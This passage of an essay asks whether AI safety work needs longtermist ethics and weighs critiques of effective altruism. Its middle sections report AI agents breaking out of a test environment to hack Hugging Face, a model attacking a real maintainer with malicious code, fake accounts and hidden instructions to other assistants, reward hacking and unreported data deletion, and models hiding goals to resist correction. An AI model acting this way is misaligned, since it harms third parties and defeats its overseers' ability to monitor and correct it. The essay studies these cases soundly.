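The third step has support in print. Carl Shulman and Bostrom wrote about "super-beneficiaries", AI systems that would gain much more from resources than people do, and considered a division in which these systems receive 99.99 per cent and people the rest. Hendrycks says this would leave humanity in a terrarium, though if the division covered the whole supercluster, people would still have a billion of Bostrom's 10 trillion stars. His stronger point is that nobody could guarantee such a compromise, and a utilitarian who had to choose between people and AI systems would have reason to choose the AI systems. If the public voted to keep people permanently in charge, a utilitarian who thought AI systems would govern better and have wonderful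 lives might be tempted to help them escape human control.

The fourth step is much weaker. To show that such people have influence, Hendrycks cites the Amodeis' domestic ties to Karnofsky and the former marriage between MacAskill and Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models. Marriages and shared houses are poor evidence of anyone's moral theory. Hendrycks also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they think AI is fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and they cover the whole profession rather than effective altruists.

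Pedersen and Moss asked effective altruists a closely related question: whether most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds. Respondents were mildly sceptical on average, and many disagreed strongly. This counts against Hendrycks's picture of the movement as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the people he has in mind, because respondents who agreed also tended to give AI risk a higher priority, and the survey doesn't separate out staff at AI companies.

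In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one reader on the movement's forum remarked that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian may also want people to stay in control because AI systems might feel nothing, or might suffer. Another reader pointed out that a person who hoped for a universe of happy AI systems would still have to solve alignment first, since a misaligned system would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's well-being. This gives utilitarians and their critics a common interest in safety research for now, but leaves open what the utilitarians would do once alignment was solved.

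Another objection was that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied for them. Hendrycks prefers a theory he calls Eigenism, which weights each being's well-being by how closely connected it is to the person deciding. According to one reader, the theory's figures give the family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined. If that is right, it conflicts with common sense at least as badly as the utilitarian conclusion does. The person who shared the article also disagreed with its conclusions, but thought effective altruists needed a good answer to it.

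Williams (2026) makes a related charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the same magazine in the month of Anthropic's share offering. Williams argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

The movement's donors have invested in Anthropic, and the movement hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff. Both facts support the charge of closeness, and these ties can cause trouble even if everyone is honest. An organisation that expects a large gift of Anthropic shares has a financial reason not to call for a ban on what Anthropic is building, and its staff may find good arguments against a ban more easily. Coefficient Giving has promised to pass any shares from its new AI investments to a malaria charity, which removes the incentive for one funder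 but doesn't affect gifts from Anthropic's employees.

Yet some people still criticise Anthropic publicly despite the money. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which campaigners wrote in response to the share offering, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its reputation for safety to win investors and political influence. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed it, as did Geoffrey Irving, whose new research group is one of Coefficient Giving's largest grantees. Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, also signed. He wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and Hendrycks criticises him for welcoming humanity's replacement.

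## The case for AI safety without longtermism

Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon could sign the same statement about Anthropic without agreeing on how much the distant future matters. The basic argument for AI safety research doesn't depend on that question either. It has five premises, and none of them mentions people who haven't been born:

1. People may soon build AI systems more capable than they are.
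2. Current methods don't reliably give such systems the goals that their developers intend.
3. A very capable system with the wrong goals could kill or disempower many people who are alive now.
4. Work done today can make this less likely.
5. Ordinary concern for living people is enough to justify the cost of that work.

Wiener, Good and Russell supplied much of the reasoning. Since then, researchers have gathered plenty of evidence that training goes wrong, but the evidence that this could end in catastrophe is still mostly expert judgement.

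### How soon, and how fast the world would change

In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave an even chance that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had earlier estimated a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 people could affordably build AI systems that plan and that outperform humans in important fields. Shulman and Thornley cite both forecasts in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and give a reason to suspect that they are too slow. On two of four standard tests, the best AI results of June 2022 fell outside the range that forecasters had thought 90 per cent likely ten months earlier.

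Both forecasts also predate agents that can work for long periods without supervision. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents had been communicating and working together beforehand, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Breaking into a technology company takes skill, but the incident shows ability in only one area.

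Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI could transform society but doubt it will do so quickly. They expect the slow pace of change in people and organisations to delay this transformation more than any shortage of capable models. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic program, for example, still has to retrain its doctors and satisfy its insurers. Two of them made a similar case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and objects to treating it like a separate species.

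This is a good objection to forecasts of sudden economic change. It is less reassuring about harmful agents, because the ones that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt them. But killing or subduing billions of people would be much harder than stealing test answers, and would probably require control of laboratories, factories or weapons, where slow procedures and human approval get in the way. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the danger is smaller and there is more time to deal with it. They still want a broad set of defences, including alignment and, most importantly, resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

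Sinha (2026) is more dismissive, arguing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that panic about rogue machine minds and utopian promises about AI both depend on broken metaphors that misdirect public concern. By Sinha's count, safety fears have dominated public debate about once a year since 2023. In September 2026 the causes were the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha is right that loose language helps spread such fears, but the break-in was a real event, however people describe it.

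### An attack during a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several AI models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and run it without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models.

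In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have mistaken a real maintainer for a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary in up to 16 places to say or imply that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it what an attack would do.

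After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit ban therefore usually stopped the attack, but information about the victim did not, even when the model could correctly state what that information implied.

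Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". This pattern could weaken an important safeguard, because developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning, and a plausible excuse may get past the monitor.

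Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in this comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment.

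### Cheating on ordinary work

Agents also misbehave on much more routine tasks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a test for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, using figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA.

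| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even the lowest of these rates could matter at scale. A company that ran a million similar tasks with GPT-6.2 Astra could expect about 8,000 instances of cheating. The rate is probably lower in everyday work, because Gray Swan chose its scenarios to study cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

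Agents that rarely cheat alone may do so more often in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Some agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat that had passed, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents who had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen nothing.

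### From cheating to catastrophe

These results are strong evidence that current methods don't reliably give AI systems the intended goals, because a few clear failures are enough to show that a method is unreliable. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill or disempower large numbers of people.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the research group METR, lists real cases of overreach and deception by AI agents. The agents were trying to finish a task that people had set, using means those people would have forbidden. In 25 of the cases they both overreached and deceived, but in none of those did they effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs. METR thinks that some incidents came close in severity to what agents would need to set up a small unauthorised copy of themselves. Keeping that copy running while people made a serious effort to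 shut it down appears to be well beyond them. A system that takes control of a country would need to keep pursuing its aims for a long time against people who were trying to stop it.

Serious incidents also seem to be rare. In four earlier cases, testers told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts picked out by an initial scan, and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. This is useful evidence, though the reviewing model could share some blind spots with the models it reviewed.

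Good test results are limited evidence of safety, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. AISI also says that good behaviour in a limited number of scenarios where models had the chance to undermine safety research doesn't prove that they will always behave well in real use.

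The connection between petty cheating and disaster therefore depends partly on theory. Shulman and Thornley describe a program trained to win a video game by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When its developers moved the coin, the program ignored it and kept going right, so it had learned a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one. A far more capable system with the wrong goal might understand that its developers would correct it if they noticed. It would then have a reason to behave well in training and conceal its real goal until AI systems were collectively powerful enough to resist. Some experimental evidence also supports the connection. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points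 to larger problems*, reports the same concern about Gray Swan's results.

Experts' estimates of the danger vary considerably. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent over the next century, and Carlsmith puts it above 10 per cent by 2070. In the 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley admit that slight rewording of the questions in an earlier survey changed researchers' answers implausibly. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these numbers against, so someone who prefers 1 or 0.1 per cent isn't ignoring established facts.

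### Evidence that safety work helps

Gray Swan's table suggests that a developer can change how often its models misbehave, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. It is unclear from the table whether Neon learned to be more honest or to recognise tests. METR's list is more encouraging, because routine monitoring could have caught every incident on it. Vaid's experiments suggest another easy precaution, keeping rejected work out of the record that other agents can see.

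All this evidence comes from systems that people can still catch and correct. A method that stops today's models from deleting files may fail on a system that can hide its intentions, and as far as anyone knows, researchers have no such system to test it on. Some safety work may do harm, for example by making a dangerous product easier to sell. The case for funding safety research must therefore allow for some of it achieving nothing or making things worse.

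### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

Suppose a programme of safety work would lower the chance that AI kills everyone from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. The world has a little over 8 billion people.

- 8 billion × 0.001 = 8 million expected lives.
- 8 million × $5,000 = $40 billion.

The best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who cares only about living people should therefore prefer this programme to malaria nets if it costs less than $40 billion, about 22 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

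| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Spending justified at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 8 million | $40 billion |
| The catastrophe would kill half of all people | 4 million | $20 billion |
| The work has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.1 points | 1.6 million | $8 billion |
| The work lowers the risk by 0.01 points | 800,000 | $4 billion |
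| The work lowers the risk by one in a million | 8,000 | $40 million |
| The work is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount | 0 | Nothing |

A sceptic can reject the case while accepting that safety work reduces the risk. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people build AI more capable than themselves in the next few decades, a 5 per cent chance that its goals then go badly wrong, and a 1 per cent chance that this kills everyone. The three multiply to a risk of 0.01 per cent. If safety work removes a tenth of that risk, it saves 80,000 expected lives, worth $400 million at $5,000 a life. Even if the $1.85 billion that donors expect to give this year achieved the whole reduction, it would cost about $23,000 a life, and malaria nets would be a much better use of the money.

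For a donor who counts only living people, the case for AI safety can fail even on longtermists' own figures. If $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, it saves 80,000 expected lives among the 8 billion people alive. That is $12,500 per life, about two and a half times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 1 per cent instead of their 0.1 per cent, the same proportional cut brings the cost down to $1,250 per life, well below that of bed nets.

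### What a government should pay

Nearly everything that rich countries' governments buy is less cost-effective than malaria nets, so that alone doesn't make something a waste of money. The US Department of Transportation values saving one American life at $11.8 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. That figure comes from what people are willing to pay for small reductions in their own risk of death and from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs.

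Shulman and Thornley used this ordinary method, cost-benefit analysis, to ask how much the US government should spend on preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combined Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war into a 17 per cent risk over the next century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if spread evenly. On these estimates, an average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

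They then considered a package of measures against all three dangers, with a total cost of less than $400 billion over ten years, and made deliberately cautious assumptions about its benefits:

1. The package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of the population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
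3. Among 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the department uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth buying even if we give future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

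The calculation is less informative about AI than it looks, because most of the money is for work on pandemics. At most $10 billion is for AI safety and policy, and the analysis doesn't separately estimate what this part achieves. But on the same cautious assumptions, and counting only Americans alive today, $10 billion of AI safety work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 52,000. Matching the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets would require a much larger reduction in risk.

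Ord's 10 per cent also fits poorly into the cost-benefit sum, which treats it as a risk of billions of deaths. His figure covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could include an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. Anyone who thinks a takeover is more likely to disempower people than kill them should use a lower figure for deaths and add something for the loss of freedom, which the department's method doesn't price. Shulman and Thornley also concede that the AI risk may be lower in this decade than in later ones.

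The chapter is mainly advice to longtermists. It argues that a government that acted on longtermism would impose extreme costs on its citizens, who would soon vote it out. Cost-benefit analysis is already standard in Washington and would justify funding many of the same measures. This is good political advice, but the chapter's figures don't depend on whether that advice works, and someone who has never heard of longtermism can check them.

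### Alexander's argument that the outlooks agree

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made the same point for a general audience in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He cited an estimate that AI able to transform the world had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Unaligned AI arriving on those dates "might kill you and everyone you know", he wrote, so it seemed odd to begin by asking listeners to care equally about their descendants in the year 30,000. The columnist Matthew Yglesias took a similar position that year in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, whose subtitle says that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

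Alexander accepted that the two outlooks could differ in theory. He imagined a choice between rescuing a billion people from poverty for certain and having a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive today, while a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. But he had to invent the certain rescue to make the example work, and he thought such choices almost never arise in reality.

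Alexander's calculation for actual donors is more open to challenge. He reckoned that a one in a million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 living people, and that GiveWell's charities could save that many for $30 million. He argued that donors should reach the same conclusion with or without longtermism, because spending $30 million on existential risk would probably reduce it by much more than one in a million. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, however, a one in a million reduction costs $100 million. Alexander's claim that longtermism makes little practical difference therefore depends on his being more optimistic about safety work than they were.

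MacAskill replied in the comments that he doubted the two groups agreed, and that any agreement was "a very fragile state of affairs". He thought that if AI progress slowed, people who had joined because they feared for their own lives might leave, although the long-term problem would remain. He also worried that developers might solve alignment and then use AI to make bad values permanent. Another commenter answered that people working on AI risk have to accept the arguments about AI in any case, and that once they do, they hardly need longtermism as well.

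### Where the long view still changes the answer

Longtermism makes the most difference when the reduction in extinction risk is very small. Suppose that a $1 million project would lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 million, the reduction that Bostrom valued at 100 million lives. It would save only 80 living people in expectation, at $12,500 each, so a donor who counts only living people would do better to buy bed nets. In a more extreme example, quoted in *More Longtermism* (2022), Yglesias supposed that killing half of humanity would reduce the risk of extinction from climate change from 0.001 to 0.0001 per cent. If only living people count, this would cause 4 billion deaths to save about 72,000 lives in expectation. Bostrom's arithmetic gives a benefit of 90 billion lives, so a longtermist needs a separate moral rule against killing to avoid recommending the killings.

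The outlooks also differ on when to stop spending. Under cost-benefit analysis, a government stops once the next project costs more than its citizens would pay for the added safety. A government guided by strong longtermism would continue. Shulman and Thornley write that such a government might, for example, pay scientists high salaries to stay away from risky technology, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all.

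They don't think these extra measures would reduce the danger much, because the best projects would already be funded and precautions tend to overlap. If one precaution halves a 1 per cent risk, it removes half a percentage point, and a second one that halves the remaining risk removes only a quarter of a point. The argument is convincing for pandemics, where many useful measures are fairly cheap. It is weaker for AI if the most effective measure turns out to be a long worldwide halt to development, which would be extremely expensive and which no amount of cheap research could replace.

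For someone who counts only people alive today, Parfit's war that kills everyone is about 1 per cent worse than his war that kills 99 per cent. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 0.1 per cent, so on this view nuclear weapons deserve more attention than longtermists usually give them. Refuges in which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilization deserve very little attention, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If each American gave $5 a year, this would raise $1.65 billion a year.

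In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, which Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The proportion rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

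#### How long to wait

The sharpest practical disagreement may be about delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year. If safe and very capable AI would speed up medicine enough to prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths.

- Counting only living people, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or about one in 1,300.
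- Counting 10¹⁴ future lives, the lowest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill considered, it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 6 million ÷ 10¹⁴, or about one in 17 million.

A person who puts the risk at 2 per cent and cares only about the living should accept a one-year pause that lowers it to 1.9 per cent, but reject a ten-year pause that lowers it to 1.5 per cent, because the longer pause would lose 60 million lives and save only 40 million in expectation. A longtermist should accept both. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, as some enthusiasts hope, even the one-year pause would be a mistake for someone who cares only about the living.

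MacAskill warned Alexander that people who accept the importance of AI but not longtermism might become accelerationists, because they might notice how much aligned AI could do for them personally and decide that the risk was worth taking. The argument from living people's interests supports research on making AI safe, which could also bring the benefits sooner if developers are waiting for it. It offers much less support for a long halt, unless the risk is high or the halt would greatly reduce it.

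### Hinton, Bengio and public opinion

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Neither gave a longtermist reason when he began to warn about AI in 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely. He said he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. His main reason was that thousands of copies of one digital model can each learn something different and share it almost instantly, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly. He has also pointed out that there are very few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

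Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only a few years or decades. ChatGPT had changed his mind, and he has spoken of his fear for his children and grandson. His reasons didn't come from effective altruism, though Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the movement, was among the first donors to LawZero, the safety research organisation he launched in 2025. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, watched the same advances and has long maintained that fears of extinction are exaggerated.

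Much of the public is worried too, as the 2026 *Politico* poll found. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. This isn't evidence that they would accept a ten-year pause, because it is easy to support rules in a survey that doesn't mention what you might lose through delay. Their concern may be fairly new. In tests that MacAskill described to Alexander in 2022, AI came last among about ten risks that people thought the government should prepare for.

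## When the origins of an idea count against it

Even if the case for AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism, many public advocates of AI safety know one another, read the same books and take money from the same funders. Critics on the left and the right treat this as a reason to dismiss the advocates' arguments. Sometimes these critics commit the genetic fallacy, which means accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from.

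The origin of an idea matters more when people are less able to check the idea for themselves. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by a fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream doesn't count for or against the ring structure, because chemists could compare the idea with how benzene behaves. In 1929 Kathleen Lonsdale used X-rays to show that the ring is flat. If nobody could have run such tests and Kekulé had asked people to trust him, the dream would have been a good reason to doubt his idea.

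### Witnesses, funders and shared sources

Most people can't check claims about AI directly, because they haven't trained a large model or seen a company's internal logs. They rely on the testimony of people who have, so it isn't a fallacy to ask whether a witness is in a position to know, or whether the witness would make the same claim if it were false.

Selective funding can mislead readers even when every researcher is honest. Suppose a hundred teams test whether AI models secretly plan against their users, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If no model does any such planning, about five teams will still appear to find it. If a funder then pays only those five to write up their work, readers will see five honest papers that agree with one another and are all wrong. Funders also decide which questions get no funding. Effective altruist donors supply most of the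 philanthropic money for AI safety, so it is fair to ask which questions they have left out. Readers can also judge a result better if they know how often the test found nothing. For example, AISI's statement that 10 of its 122 runs went wrong is more informative than ten alarming transcripts would have been without the total.

Agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from one shared source. We can calculate how much weaker with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose the odds that a danger is real are 1 to 1,000, and an expert who studies it would warn of it 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 40 per cent of the time if it weren't. A warning is twice as likely if the danger is real, so hearing one doubles the odds to 2 to 1,000.

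- If ten experts study the danger independently and all give a warning, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They become 1,024 to 1,000, slightly better than even.
- If ten experts all repeat what one author wrote, the odds double only once, to 2 to 1,000, or about 0.2 per cent.
- If three experts work independently and the other seven repeat one author, there are four sources. The odds rise by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, and the danger has about a 1.6 per cent chance of being real.

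Now suppose an expert's employer wants warnings, and she would give one 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real. Her warning leaves the odds of danger unchanged. Someone who discovers that all ten experts are in her position should go back to 1 to 1,000, but no lower, because the discovery isn't evidence of safety.

The odds that the danger is real would fall if independent experts examined it and gave no warning. In this example, silence is three times as likely when the danger isn't real (60 per cent against 20), so each silent expert would divide the odds by three. Karnofsky reasoned in roughly this way in 2012. He later decided that most of the calm experts had never looked into the question, which would make their silence very weak evidence.

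The history of AI risk has some bearing on whether to believe in it. Wiener and Posner seem to have reached their worries separately from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Turing and Good had worked together, so they shouldn't count as two independent sources, and many later effective altruists learned the argument from Bostrom, Yudkowsky or their readers. The worry has more than one independent source, but far fewer than the number of signatures on an open letter would suggest.

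### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who helped show that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. She lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In 2024, she and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published "The TESCREAL Bundle", the best-known attack on the intellectual origins of AI safety. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies, which are transhumanism, Extropianism (an optimistic 1990s version of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the hope of bringing about the technological singularity), cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

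Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle explains both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of it. Its followers expect the technology to either create a paradise or destroy humanity, and the danger gives them a reason to build it first. Gebru and Torres trace these beliefs to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human race by controlling who had children. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) accept this account and add that the bundle relies on the early eugenicists' ideas about IQ and intelligence.

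#### The history

Part of this history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of transhumanist circles. But Turing and Wiener worried about machines without belonging to any of the seven groups, and Singer's argument about the drowning child has no connection with eugenics. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to early versions of the argument in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and pointing out that transhumanism also has a left-wing tradition. Hughes was defending his own movement, having once run a transhumanist association.

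People in the bundle also strongly disagree about AI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, is the main modern representative of the bundle's cosmism. He wants to build artificial general intelligence, and in 2026 he was among effective altruism's harshest critics. You therefore can't infer whether someone fears AI from the fact that they belong to the bundle.

Even a complete history of the fear of AI couldn't show that it is mistaken. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and introduced the statistical idea of correlation a few years later, and medical researchers rightly still use correlation. Huxley helped found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, but that is no argument against protecting wildlife. The history does give people a reason to look for inherited mistakes, such as treating intelligence as a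 single quantity that a machine could have in enormous amounts. But an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whether or not intelligence is a single quantity.

#### The moral charge

Gebru and Torres say that the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people who want to build general AI. Some evidence for this is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, which used a racial slur and said that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in January 2023, when the email was about to become public, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words". Defenders reply that eugenicists ranked people by their supposed worth, whereas effective altruists count everyone's well-being equally.

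Counting everyone equally doesn't fully answer the charge, because longtermists can do so and still think it matters more to save some people than others. Beckstead wrote in his thesis that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Other things are rarely equal, since saving a life costs far less in a poor country, but a person can object to this reasoning without appealing to its origins.

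Silva makes the related objection that if only harm to all of humanity counts as a catastrophe, then harm to Black people doesn't count as one, however severe it is. Most of the safety policies that leading AI companies publish set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination. The exceptions are Nvidia's policy, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's. Human extinction would kill every Black person too, which is a reason to rank extinction first but not to leave discrimination out.

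#### The factual claims

Gebru and Torres also claim that nobody can properly test a general AI system for safety. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no specification to test it against. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks instead.

Developers can reply that general-purpose models now exist and that testers learn useful things about them. But no set of tests covers everything such a model might do, and AISI gives a similar warning about its own results. This part of the critique supports the worry about AI risk, because people have reason to fear building a very capable general system if nobody can show that it is safe. Some of the safety advocates whom Gebru and Torres criticise also want companies to stop building such systems.

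Gebru had made a different factual claim in *Wired* in November 2022. She argued that wealthy effective altruists were drawing students and research money into building and aligning ever larger models in the name of safety, and away from the people such models already harm. The movement did help pay for larger models, through the early grant to OpenAI and the investments in Anthropic.

The effect on research is harder to establish. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the yearly total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

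The method partly explains the contrast. The classification put each paper in a single class and counted discrimination as part of ethics, so a paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally count as ethics. It also used only titles and abstracts. The growth of safety research is a more reliable finding, but it doesn't show that the movement caused the growth or that ethics research lost anything as a result. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as Gebru's article, and AI companies then had their own reasons to study how to control their products.

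Critics can object to the same ideas without tracing their origins. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that extreme positions about superintelligence have analytic weaknesses that get in the way of governing AI well. Readers can assess this criticism by looking at the arguments, whoever made them.

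### The attacks of September 2026

The political attacks came after several alarming events. In July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. On 14 September President Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". The Department of War published its post, "Americanism, not effective altruism", at about the same time.

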